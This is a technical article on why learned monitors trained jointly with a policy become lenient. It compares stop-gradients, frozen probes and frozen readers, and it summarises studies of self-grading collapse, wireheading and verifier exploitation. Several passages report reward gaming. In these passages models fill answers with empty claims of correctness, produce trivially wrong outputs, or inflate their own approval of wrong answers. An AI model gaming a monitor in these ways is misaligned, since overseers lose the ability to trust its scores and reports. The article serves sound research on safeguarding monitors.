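# Frozen critics and stopped gradients as safeguards against a biased monitor

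## What a learned monitor is and how its training can be tied to the policy's

A learned monitor is a model that developers train to tell when another model has failed. It judges the policy, which is the model that produces the outputs or takes the actions and that training is meant to improve. A monitor that scores a finished piece of work is called a verifier. One that estimates how much reward a policy will earn from a given situation is called a critic. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads a property from a network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

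Developers use monitors to choose among several attempts at a task and to supply the reward when training the policy. Sometimes they use joint training, which updates the monitor and policy in the same run, with shared weights, a shared objective, or both. Joint training may make the monitor lenient, meaning that it tends to approve failed outputs, because approving more outputs can raise the training score just as better work can. Stopping gradients and freezing the monitor are two different safeguards against this, though people often treat them as one.

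For example, a coding agent might be a language model that responds to a bug report by reading the project's code, running commands and submitting a patch. The agent is the policy, and the monitor predicts whether the patch works. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) defines a verifier as a procedure that scores a candidate patch, and distinguishes procedures that run the code, usually through unit tests, from those that score the patch without running it. Running tests bases the verdict on what the code does but can require a separate set-up for each task. Scoring without execution takes fewer resources but can be less reliable, partly because style sometimes affects the scores.

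The monitor in Shum, Hui and colleagues' *SWE-RM* (2025) is a separate language model that reads the whole record of an agent's attempt and then answers YES (resolved) or NO (unresolved). Its score, between 0 and 1, is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Test results supplied the labels for its training, but the finished monitor needs no tests and runs no code.

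### Gradients, and what a reward does to them

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, written θ. Training sets an objective J(θ) and computes its gradient ∇J(θ), which gives, for every weight, how fast J would rise if that weight rose slightly. One update moves all the weights a small step in the direction of the gradient:

θ ← θ + η ∇J(θ)

Here η is the step size. Programmers usually minimise a loss instead, which is the objective with its sign reversed. Software computes the gradient by working backwards from the objective through every operation that produced it, so the update can change any weight used in the calculation.

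Suppose the policy and monitor share a network. One trunk turns the bug report and the patch into activations, a policy head turns those activations into probabilities for the next piece of text, and a monitor head turns them into a score. Each head has its own weights, but the trunk receives the sum of their gradients. An update meant to improve the monitor therefore also changes how the agent writes code, and vice versa.

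*FoAViS* (2026) describes the same structure for an image classifier that looks at a picture through a series of glimpses. A policy head chooses where to look next, using features from a shared memory and trunk. Without a stop-gradient, the policy loss adds its gradient to that of the classification loss in both the memory and the trunk. With a stop-gradient on the features, the policy loss still trains the policy head but adds no gradient to the memory or trunk, because the features are treated as constants.

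Reinforcement learning needs one more idea, because no derivative leads from "the tests passed" back through the text that the agent sampled. Policy-gradient methods avoid the need for one. The policy samples several patches for the same bug, each patch y receives a reward R(y), and the update is the average over patches of

(R(y) − b) ∇ log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gave to patch y, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of the group or a critic's estimate. The difference R(y) − b is the advantage. Suppose four patches earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.4, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, and the update makes the two better patches more probable and the two worse ones less so. The reward only scales each patch's gradient. Nobody differentiates it.

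Adding 0.1 to all four rewards also raises their average by 0.1, so every advantage stays the same. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026), on agents for medical reasoning, notes that this is true of any shift that is equal across the group. If a monitor became more generous to every patch by the same amount, the change would therefore not affect this update, but it would greatly affect anyone who used a fixed score cutoff to decide which patches to ship.

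A stop-gradient, also called detaching, tells the software to use a quantity as a plain number. The documentation of JAX, a numerical library for Python, describes its version as a function that returns its input unchanged while differentiation treats the value as a constant. PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach* likewise returns a result cut off from the record of operations that the software would otherwise retrace. For the coding agent, two lines of pseudocode are enough:

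```
reward = stop_gradient(monitor(patch))
loss   = -(reward - baseline) * log_prob(policy, patch)
```

The second line sends a gradient into the policy through `log_prob`. It sends none through `reward`, however the monitor computed it.

### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

The stop-gradient only has work to do if the monitor's score depends on weights that the update can change. Take a monitor that reads the policy's own activations, and write its score for patch y as s(y). The average score can then rise in two ways. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, derive the gradient for a penalty on an unwanted concept. For a reward, with their discounting of later steps left out, it becomes

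∇ E[s(y)] = E[s(y) ∇ log π(y)] + E[∇ s(y)]

where E is the average over patches that the policy samples. The policy-gradient term, E[s(y) ∇ log π(y)], changes which patches the agent writes. The term E[∇ s(y)] changes the score of a patch that the agent has already written: it moves the weights so that the same text produces different activations and, through them, a better score. An attached score keeps both terms. A detached score keeps only the policy-gradient term.

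Detaching only stops gradients. As Fel and colleagues write, "detachment does not freeze the reader". If the monitor reads the current policy's activations, each update slightly changes the weights that process a patch, so the same patch may get a different score afterwards.

A monitor with separate weights can still be trained jointly with the agent. SWE-RM has its own network, so updates to the agent cannot alter it. But a developer could keep training such a monitor while the agent trains, either on the agent's latest patches or towards an objective that rewards the two together.

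A frozen probe keeps its own weights fixed while the network underneath it may change. A linear probe computes

s = v · z + c

where z is the list of activations, v a list of weights and c a constant. Freezing the probe fixes v and c, while z still comes from the policy and moves whenever the policy does. Nor does freezing v stop a gradient from passing through v into z. A frozen probe with an attached score can therefore push the policy's activations towards whatever the probe scores well, even though no weight in the probe ever changes.

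A frozen reader fixes every part of the scoring, including the layers that produce the activations. In Fel and colleagues' version, the policy writes the text, a copy of the model with its initial weights reads it, and the probe reads the copy's activations. A saved patch therefore has the same score at the end of training as at the beginning. Training still optimises the text, so it may find bad patches that this reader overrates.

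One practical test tells the arrangements apart: put a patch in a drawer and score it again at the end of the run.

| Arrangement | What stays fixed | Can the saved patch's score change? |
|---|---|---|
| Detached score | The score, within one update | Yes, if the monitor or the network it reads keeps changing |
| Separate weights | Nothing, unless the developer also freezes the monitor | Yes, if the monitor's own training continues |
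| Frozen probe on a changing network | The probe's weights | Yes, because the activations change |
| Frozen reader | Every weight used in scoring | No |

Designs can combine these. For example, a reward from a fixed probe on the current policy, used as in the pseudocode above, is a detached score that comes from a frozen probe but not from a frozen reader.

### Ranking failures and letting them through

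A developer needs more than one measure of the monitor to find out whether a safeguard worked. One property to measure is discrimination, which is how well the monitor ranks failures apart from successes. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which medical statisticians call the C-statistic. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines it using all pairs of one case with the outcome and one without, as the share of pairs in which the case with the outcome has the higher prediction. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

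Suppose the monitor scores six patches, three that work and three that don't, and the developer accepts anything at 0.5 or above.

| | Working patches | Failing patches | AUROC | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 | 8/9 | 0 of 3 |
| Every score raised by 0.25 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.35 | 8/9 | 2 of 3 |
| Working patches marked down | 0.40, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 | 3/9 | 0 of 3 |

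With the original scores, the working patches at 0.70 and 0.55 each outscore all three failures, and the one at 0.40 outscores two, so eight of the nine pairs are ranked correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.89. Raising every score by 0.25 doesn't change the order, so the AUROC stays at 0.89, but two failures now clear the threshold where none did before. The monitor has become lenient without losing any discrimination. Lowering the scores of the working patches instead makes the ranking worse than chance, but still no failures clear the threshold because no patches do.

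A developer who tracked only AUROC would miss the leniency, so leniency needs a separate measure. The simplest is the share of failures that pass a threshold fixed in advance, though a developer who tracked only that would mistake the useless monitor for a strict one. Another is the average score minus the actual success rate, which *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* lists as calibration-in-the-large. For the six patches, this difference goes from −0.08 to +0.17 when every score rises by 0.25.

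Real monitors can also rank attempts about equally well but differ in calibration. Shum and colleagues trained versions of their monitor on different mixtures of successful and failed attempts. On one agent's attempts, a version trained on equal numbers of each had an AUROC of 0.782, and a version trained on eight failures for every success had 0.778. Their expected calibration errors, the typical gap between a score and the frequency of success at that score, were 0.132 and 0.349. This measure ignores the direction of the gap, so a large value could mean that the monitor is too lenient or too harsh.

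The patches used for the measurement must also stay the same. *Model-Based ROC Curve*, a paper on medical risk models, points out that a model's measured discrimination depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model. Training a policy changes that mix almost by design. If the agent stops making its most obvious mistake, the failing patch at 0.10 disappears from the original row, and five of the remaining six pairs are correct. AUROC falls from 0.89 to 0.83 even though the remaining patches' scores haven't changed.

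*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems in one evaluation. Its agent writes a test for its own patch, and the test acts as the verifier. The paper evaluates the tests from each stage of training on the same frozen bank of labelled patches and reports correct rejections and correct acceptances separately. Between the supervised stage and the end of reinforcement learning, rejection of wrong patches rose from 73.0% to 87.4%, and acceptance of correct ones rose from 72.0% to 80.0%. If the verifier had only become stricter, it would have accepted fewer correct patches.

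### The original monitor and the refitted one

When a monitor reads a network that changes during training, a developer can ask afterward whether the original monitor, as it stood before the policy was trained, still works, and whether a new one fitted to the trained policy would work. *Performance of IMPACT, CRASH and Nijmegen models in predicting six month outcome*, a validation study on patients with brain injuries, addresses both questions for medical models. It reports the AUROC of existing models on new patients and the AUROC of the same models refitted on those patients.

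Comparing the original probe with a refitted one can detect representation drift, in which the network still encodes the information but in a way the original probe misreads. Suppose the activations have two coordinates. Before training, working patches sit at (1, 0) and failing ones at (−1, 0), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Training then moves working patches to (0, 1) and failing ones to (0, −1). The original probe now gives every patch a score of zero, so it does no better than chance, while a refitted probe reads the second coordinate and separates the patches perfectly. Poor performance from the original probe alongside good performance from the refitted one is the typical sign of drift.

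The old probe can remain useful after drift. If the points had rotated by only 60 degrees, working patches would sit at about (0.5, 0.87) and failing ones at (−0.5, −0.87), so the first coordinate would still rank them correctly, with half the margin. Drift can also make the probe more lenient without changing its ranking. If training adds 2 to every patch's first coordinate, the original probe orders the patches exactly as before, but a failing patch now scores 1 instead of −1 and passes a threshold of zero. The original and refitted probes would have the same AUROC here, so comparing them also requires counting the failing patches each one accepts.

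If both monitors do badly, the cause is less certain. The network may have stopped encoding the property, or it may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Fel and colleagues therefore extend the comparison in steps, from the original probe to a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe, a different layer and finally a different model. In several of their tests, they also run the same saved texts through successive versions of the policy, so that a change in the texts is not mistaken for a change in the encoding.

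Refitting also requires fresh labels, so somebody has to determine, without relying on the monitor under test, which of the trained policy's patches failed. And a good score from the refitted monitor gives little reassurance to a developer whose deployed system still runs the original monitor.

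## Why a jointly trained monitor becomes lenient

Suppose a developer trains the coding agent and its monitor together, and the objective is the monitor's average approval of the agent's patches. The argument that the monitor will become lenient goes like this:

1. Training moves the weights in whatever direction raises average approval.
2. Average approval rises when the agent writes more patches that work. It also rises when the monitor approves more of the patches that the agent was already writing, broken ones included.
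3. An update that reaches both the agent and the monitor can produce either change.
4. The objective measures only approval, so a gain in approval counts the same whichever change produced it.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on rewards from its own yes-or-no verdicts. With a separate, fixed verifier, the policy can increase its reward only by writing more of what the verifier already approves. When the same weights write and judge the answers, the reward can also rise because the verdicts on unchanged answers become more generous. The paper calls this gradient coupling. At the extreme, the model says yes to almost everything, which the paper calls always-yes collapse.

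The argument shows that training rewards leniency, but not how much leniency to expect. That depends on whether a particular update can change the monitor at all and whether anything else in the objective penalizes leniency.

### A worked model

Three numbers are enough to model both: the quality q of the agent's work, the monitor's leniency b and its discrimination d. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

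- The agent's patch works with probability p = σ(q).
- The monitor approves a working patch with probability σ(b + d).
- The monitor approves a failing patch with probability σ(b − d).

Average approval is then

J = p σ(b + d) + (1 − p) σ(b − d)

Start at q = 0, b = 0 and d = 1. Half the patches work, and the monitor approves 73% of those and 27% of the failures. Writing σ′(x) for the slope σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), the gradient has three parts:

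∂J/∂q = p(1 − p)[σ(b + d) − σ(b − d)] ≈ 0.116

∂J/∂b = p σ′(b + d) + (1 − p) σ′(b − d) ≈ 0.197

∂J/∂d = p σ′(b + d) − (1 − p) σ′(b − d) = 0

An update with step size 1 raises the agent's success rate from 50% to about 53%, and the share of failures that the monitor approves from 27% to about 31%. Roughly three-quarters of the gain in J comes from leniency. Better discrimination does not raise J here, because a sharper monitor approves more of the successes and fewer of the failures, and the two effects cancel when there are equal numbers of each. If b has already risen to 1 and half the patches still fail, ∂J/∂d is about −0.07, so J increases when the monitor gets worse at telling patches apart.

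∂J/∂b is positive for all values of q, b and d, so more leniency always increases J. That 0.197 is larger than 0.116 means little, because one unit of q may be easier or harder for a real network to change than one unit of b.

The monitor's initial accuracy also strongly affects the gradients. With d = 3, it approves 95% of working patches and 5% of failing ones, and the gradient becomes 0.226 for quality and 0.045 for leniency. If the monitor starts out lenient instead, with b = 3 and d = 1, it approves 98% of working patches and 88% of failing ones, so fixing a patch barely changes its chance of approval, and the gradient for quality drops to 0.025.

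A stop-gradient on b and d leaves only the gradient of 0.116 for quality. This fully solves the problem in this model, but only because q, b and d are separate numbers. In a shared network, one weight may affect several of them. Suppose that raising a shared weight by 1 raises q by 1 and b by 0.5. With the score attached, the gradient for that weight is 0.116 + 0.5 × 0.197, or about 0.214. Detaching the score reduces it to 0.116, but each step still raises b by half as much as q. If raising the weight lowered b by 0.5 instead, the detached gradient would still be 0.116, and the monitor would become stricter. Detaching therefore removes the incentive to make the monitor lenient, but the monitor can still become more lenient or stricter as a side effect.

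### The two-term gradient

The gradients for quality and leniency match the two terms, introduced earlier with the stop-gradient, that make up the gradient of an average score. Those terms come from the product rule, because each patch y adds π(y) s(y) to the average and both factors may depend on the weights:

∇ Σ π(y) s(y) = Σ s(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇s(y)

Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y), the first sum is the policy-gradient term, which corresponds to the 0.116. The second sum, here called the score term, corresponds to the 0.197.

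Fel and colleagues derive the full version for a cost that accumulates as a model writes. The policy writes a text τ of T steps in response to a prompt x. At step t, a reader gives the text so far a score z_t for some unwanted concept, and a function ρ converts the score into a cost that is never negative. A discount γ, at most 1, makes later steps count for less. The expected cost is

C = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) ρ(z_t) ]

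and its gradient is

∇C = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) ρ(z_t) ∇ log π(τ | x) ] + E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) ρ′(z_t) ∇z_t ]

Here ρ′ is the rate at which the cost rises with the score. Training lowers C. If the unwanted concept is failure, the score term therefore lowers the scores of all texts, including failed ones, which makes the monitor lenient. If a frozen copy or a separate model scores the sampled text, ∇z_t is zero and the score term vanishes.

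The score term produces leniency when the objective counts a higher score as better regardless of whether the output was any good, but it isn't harmful in itself. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) uses the same decomposition to train language models as graders. Its reward is the negative squared error between the model's predicted grade and the true one, plus a weighted log-probability of the true grade. This reward depends on the policy's weights, so the usual policy gradient would omit the score term because it assumes no such dependence. Including the term corrects the grader, because a grade that is too high has a larger error and the gradient pulls it down.

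A stop-gradient doesn't remove the incentive if the model writes its verdict as text and the update changes the log-probability of the verdict along with that of the answer. Let v = 1 for a yes and v = 0 for a no. The update then contains E[v ∇ log P(v | y)], which equals ∇P(yes | y). This is the score term again, even though the software treated the reward as a plain number. To remove it, the developer has to leave the verdict's text out of the update or stop using the verdict as the reward for that text.

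Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this kind of arrangement. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions and then graded their own answers from 0 to 1, and the training updates used the log-probabilities of both the answer and the grade. When the grade was the reward, the average grade on a summarisation task exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92. When the models still graded themselves but an outside measure supplied the reward, the gap was about 0.55, so much of the overconfidence didn't come from using the grade as the reward. On classifying film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward.

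### Do true labels correct the monitor?

The obvious objection is that developers train monitors on labels. A monitor that approves broken patches gets those labels wrong, so its own loss should push it back. The worked model can include this by adding the monitor's log-likelihood, which is highest when the monitor's approval probabilities match the labels:

L = p log σ(b + d) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(b − d))

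The objective becomes J + λL, where λ is the weight on the labels. Hold p at 0.5 and d at 1, so that only leniency can change. The slope of L with respect to b is p − J, the success rate minus the approval rate, so the labels do pull b down whenever the monitor approves more patches than work. But the approval objective still pulls b up, and the two balance where

J − p = (1/λ) ∂J/∂b

| Weight on the labels, λ | Where b settles | Failures approved |
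|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 29% |
| Labels only | 0 | 27% |

With a weight of 1, the monitor is trained on correct labels throughout but still ends up approving about 49% of failures, up from 27%. It approves 68% of all patches when only half of them work. Larger weights reduce the bias, which is roughly proportional to 1/λ once λ is large. They never remove it completely, because ∂J/∂b is always positive and so J must stay above p.

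The objection is stronger if the monitor's discrimination can improve too. Suppose a monitor can recognise every failure and choose its approval probability a for each one separately. Approving a failure with probability a adds a to the objective, and the labels contribute λ log(1 − a), a penalty that grows with a. The best choice is a = 1 − λ when λ is below 1, and zero otherwise, so at λ = 0.5 even this monitor would approve half of the failures. A large enough label weight therefore limits leniency to cases that the monitor can't tell apart. How much this helps depends on how many such cases there are, and they probably include the patches for which a developer most wants a monitor.

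Dash and colleagues similarly argue that training their shared model on labelled verdicts doesn't fully remove the incentive to be lenient, since more generous verdicts on the policy's own samples can still improve the objective. They therefore also penalize yes votes on selected items in answers that fell short of full marks.

### Five routes of influence

The worked model covers approval that directly trains the monitor. Training can affect a monitor, or what its approval is worth, in other ways too, and a safeguard may block some of them and leave others open. There are five routes to check:

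1. The policy's objective changes the monitor's own weights.
2. A gradient passes through the score into the policy and pushes its outputs or activations towards whatever scores well.
3. An update meant for the policy moves weights that the monitor also uses.
4. The policy's outputs become the monitor's training data.
5. Reward alone makes the monitor's existing errors more common, without changing the monitor.

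A gradient can pass through a monitor's score without the policy's objective training the monitor. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that generates text by refining continuous values. Its critic learns to predict the verified reward from intermediate states of the policy's attempts, so the policy's objective doesn't train the critic to be lenient. But the policy's update differentiates the critic's prediction back through one refinement step, which gives the policy a direction for raising the predicted reward, even where the prediction is wrong.

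The effect of moving shared weights is harder to isolate because other things usually change at the same time. Chen and Pan (2026) isolated it in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, using a model that both generates images and judges whether they match a prompt. They detached the reward in every run and trained the same parts of the policy in both conditions, with the judge using the changing shared weights in one and their original values in the other. Before training, they saved pairs of good and bad images in the model's internal format. The judge's AUROC on these pairs fell from 0.812 to 0.630 when it used the changing weights, and stayed at 0.812 when it was frozen.

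That fall shows a loss of discrimination, not leniency. But the judge's scores also rose more, relative to those of a panel of outside image-preference models, in all five shared runs than in any of the five frozen ones. Because the score was detached, the update didn't reward a more generous judge. The experiment therefore supports the idea of a harmful side effect, at least for this kind of model.

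The side effects of sharing weights can also help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for checking answers made it about as good at producing them as standard training did. Training on one task affects the other because they share weights, but whether the effect is good or bad has to be measured.

The data route can cause problems even when every label is correct. *$V_1$* (2026) trains a single model both to solve problems and to compare pairs of solutions, with test results as the labels. The paper warns that if the verifier trains on pairs of two incorrect solutions, the generator may start to produce empty or trivially wrong ones, which the verifier can easily score near zero for a high reward. The monitor isn't lenient in this case, but its training has made the policy worse. The paper also describes a failure in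 which the verifier gives every solution a score of 0.5, and prevents it with a threshold in the verifier's reward.

The monitor's own labels are weaker still. Chen and Pan periodically retrained their judge on the current policy's images, using the judge's own labels, and then froze it again. Its agreement with the outside panel recovered briefly after each retraining, but the median peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

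The remaining route needs no change in the monitor. At the worked model's starting values, the monitor approves 27% of failing patches. That could be the average of two equally common kinds, obvious failures that it approves 10% of the time and subtle ones that it approves 44% of the time. If training shifts the agent's failures entirely to the subtle kind, the monitor approves 44% of them and J rises from 0.50 to about 0.59, although the agent solves no more bugs. If the monitor approved some kind of failure more often than it approved working patches, training could raise J by replacing working patches with those failures. Testing the monitor on a saved set of patches would show no change, so a developer would also have to label the agent's latest patches to notice the problem.

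*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training raises the verifier's reward while lowering correctness. It cites inductive reasoning tasks, where a model should infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often just listed each example's label, and the verifier accepted this because it checked only those labels. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a verifier fine-tuned for mathematics did well on a fixed test set, but after about 450 training iterations its rewards diverged from the reference rewards from GPT-4o. The reference rewards later fell steeply.

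A more accurate verifier gives the policy fewer errors to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a verifier that agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgments with one that agreed on 92%. The more accurate verifier reduced exploitation, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the criteria that this verifier counted as newly satisfied. The panel was a stronger judge than either verifier but could also be wrong, so its rejections are an imperfect count of the errors.

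### What each arrangement closes

The table applies when the reward is the monitor's score and the policy produces sampled text. Any verdict the policy writes is also assumed to stay out of the policy's update, except where the score is attached.

| Arrangement | Objective trains the monitor | Gradient passes through the score | Shared weights move | Policy supplies training data | Reward alone favours errors |
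|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network, attached score | Open | Open | Open | Open if the monitor trains on the policy's outputs | Open |
| Shared network, detached score | Closed | Closed | Open | Open if the monitor trains on the policy's outputs | Open |
| Separate monitor, trained on labelled policy outputs, detached score | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Frozen probe on the changing policy, attached score | Closed | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
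| Frozen probe on the changing policy, detached score | Closed | Closed | Open | Closed | Open |
| Frozen reader | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |

For a frozen probe, "closed" in the first column refers only to the probe's own weights, not the layers beneath it. The frozen reader's row assumes that the policy outputs sampled text. If the output is continuous, as in the flow language model, a developer can differentiate through a completely frozen scorer into the policy.

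No arrangement in the table closes the reward-only route, because any imperfect score used as a reward gives the policy something to exploit. In Chen and Pan's experiment, accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, fell by 9.4 points with the shared judge and by 7.6 points with the frozen one. Freezing fully protected the judge's ranking of the saved images but prevented only a small part of the damage to new images. The frozen judge also became less useful as the policy changed. Its correlation with the outside panel on the policy's latest images fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

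## A model that grades its own answers

In May 2026, Dash and colleagues at Cohere, a language model company, tried two ways of rewarding a model for following instructions. In Soft-RLVR, a separate language model with fixed weights judges the responses of the model being trained. In Soft-SVeRL, the model being trained uses the same weights to write and grade its responses. They report that the separate verifier raised accuracy by up to 11.1 percentage points, while self-grading without safeguards lowered it by about 19.

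### The checklist reward

Both methods turn each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, writes the checklists before training, and they don't change afterwards. For example, a user might want three bullet points that mention Paris and never include "travel". The verifier answers one question for each requirement, and the reward is the share of yes answers:

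R = (1/K) Σ_k v_k

Here K is the number of items, and v_k is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. A response that has three bullet points and mentions Paris, but also uses "travel", earns 2/3. An all-or-nothing reward would give it zero, the same as a response that ignored the prompt.

Averaging also reduces noise. If the verifier's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the reward is at most 1/(4K). But averaging can't correct a verifier that approves the same kind of failure every time, and partial credit rewards responses that still break the instructions. In practice, checklists helped more with the weaker of two external verifiers. Training with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached 84.2% accuracy with checklists and 80.8% with a single overall verdict. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy was 85.0% with checklists and 85.6% with an overall verdict.

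These accuracies come from IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with requirements that a simple program can check, such as length limits and forbidden words. The policy was Command R7B, a Cohere model that had already received extra training in mathematics and code. It trained on about 56,000 prompts with the same types of requirement. Rule-based checks existed for those prompts too, but the learned rewards didn't use them, so IFEval shows whether the policy improved or only learned to get higher scores from its verifier.

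| Source of the reward | IFEval accuracy after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 73.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with checklists | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with checklists | 85.0% |
| Rule-based checks | 88.9% |

The external verifiers were fairly lenient. On responses from the starting policy, GPT-OSS-20B approved 87% of the items that passed under the rules and 28% of those that failed. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 86% and 29%. A fairly lenient verifier can therefore provide a useful reward, as long as it approves good work much more often than bad.

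### What happened when the policy judged itself

In the simplest self-grading run, IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. Dash and colleagues attribute this to always-yes collapse, the extreme leniency described earlier.

This is plausible, but they infer it from the fall in accuracy. They say the measured reward improved but don't report how often the shared verifier approved failed items, before or after training. They could have used the rule-based labels to count these errors, as they did for the external verifiers.

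A verifier that approved everything would not fully explain the fall either. The training method, GRPO, samples eight responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If all eight earn full marks, every advantage is zero and the policy stops learning from the checklist reward, so accuracy should level off. Accuracy instead dropped by 19 points, so the policy probably trained for some time on rewards that still varied and favoured worse responses. A record of the approval rate during the run would have helped to test this.

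In one of the external-verifier runs, Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the verifier, with checklists from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it started. The frozen copy was too weak a verifier to improve the policy, but it didn't make the policy worse. This suggests that the verifier's changing weights caused at least some of the damage in the self-grading run. The evidence is limited, though, because the self-grading run lasted twice as long, and the policy might have learned to exploit the frozen copy with more training.

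Zhou (2026) measured leniency directly in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, answered grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made the answers it had accepted more probable relative to those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning.

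| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers approved | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers approved | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Approval rate for correct answers minus that for wrong ones | 0.313 | 0.059 |

The last two rows come from one of three runs, but the loss of discrimination appeared in all three. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. Rewarding approval therefore seems to have caused the inflation. The amount of inflation depended heavily on how many wrong answers the model had available to approve. When the model could write out its reasoning and started at 83.6% accuracy on a related test, approval exceeded accuracy by only 8.6 points after training, compared with 73.5 points in the main experiment.

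### What a stop-gradient could have fixed

Adding a stop-gradient to the reward in Soft-SVeRL would not have prevented the collapse, because the reward is already a plain number and no gradient passes through the steps that produce it. The model writes each verdict as text. Software then converts each verdict to a yes or no vote and compares the share of yes votes with a threshold.

The model would still have an incentive to grade leniently if the update also trained the verdict text on the checklist reward, but the published algorithm doesn't appear to do this. It assigns that reward to the response and trains the verdict text only in the terms meant to stabilise the verifier. On this reading, the checklist reward could change the verdicts only by changing the weights that produce both the verdicts and the responses. Dash and colleagues describe the unprotected run less clearly. They say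 that its generator and verifier were "optimized jointly using the verifier's own reward signal", which could mean that the verdict text received the reward too.

The difference affects one of their explanations for the collapse, gradient coupling. If the update trained only the response text, it left out the score term, which favours generous verdicts, so any leniency was a side effect of changing the shared weights. If the update also trained the verdict text on the checklist reward, it directly rewarded generous verdicts. Excluding the verdict text would have removed that incentive but not the side effect.

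### Errors that the writer and the judge share

Dash and colleagues also blame what they call correlated priors, by which they mean that a model may be most overconfident when grading the responses it finds easiest to write. For example, a model that miscounts the words in its response may well miscount them again when it checks the length.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this pattern without training any models. They gave six open-weight models questions about medical images and asked each model to judge its own answers. On average, the models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept. The odds of approving a wrong answer were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times as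 high when the judge had written it.

Hiding the first answer didn't solve the problem. When the first answer was wrong and the models answered the question again without seeing it, they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it 79.0% of the time.

Zhou had much more success with a similar approach. A judge that had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer approved only 1.2% of the wrong answers, while a judge that was only told to recompute the answer approved 71.9%. The approach probably worked better here than in the medical studies mainly because Zhou's policy had answered without reasoning. When the same model worked independently on the problems it had got wrong, it could solve about 93% of them, so a new attempt usually exposed the error. A second attempt is a useful check only if it doesn't tend to repeat the first one's errors, and the medical models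 tended to misread the image in the same way twice.

Training can also make these shared errors more common without changing the judge. On a subset of 128 questions, Zhou used the judge's original weights to score the wrong answers from before and after training. The judge approved 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Much of the inflation therefore came from wrong answers that had become more convincing, and freezing the judge wouldn't have made it reject them. Some of the effect carried over to other judges. A Gemma model's approval of wrong answers rose from 76% to 92%, and a Llama model's rose from 48% to 57%.

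In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) compared a changing judge with a frozen one. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same kind of mathematics problems. The reward was the log-probability that the judge would answer yes to "Is the answer correct?", and they trained the model only on the text of its solutions. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% when the model's current weights were the judge, and results were similar with a frozen copy of the starting model.

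When the self-judged training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions filled up with empty assertions that the answer was correct. Accuracy also began to fall in runs with frozen judges from two other model families, so this kind of failure doesn't require shared weights. Averaging the model's own verdicts with those of three frozen judges didn't prevent it either.

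These results make it hard to blame the Cohere collapse on shared weights alone. They don't rule out that sharing weights had a large effect in that experiment, because the starting models differed in how well they could judge. Qwen's verdicts were accurate enough for it to learn mathematics from them, but the policy did not get any better at following instructions when a frozen copy of Command R7B was the judge. With so little useful signal in the reward, a small shift in the verdicts might do more harm.

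### Stabilising the shared verifier

To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues added two terms to the objective:

J = J_gen + λ_v J_ver − λ_p J_part

J_gen rewards the responses, J_ver trains the verdicts on labelled examples, and J_part penalizes approval. The weights λ_v and λ_p set the strength of the added terms.

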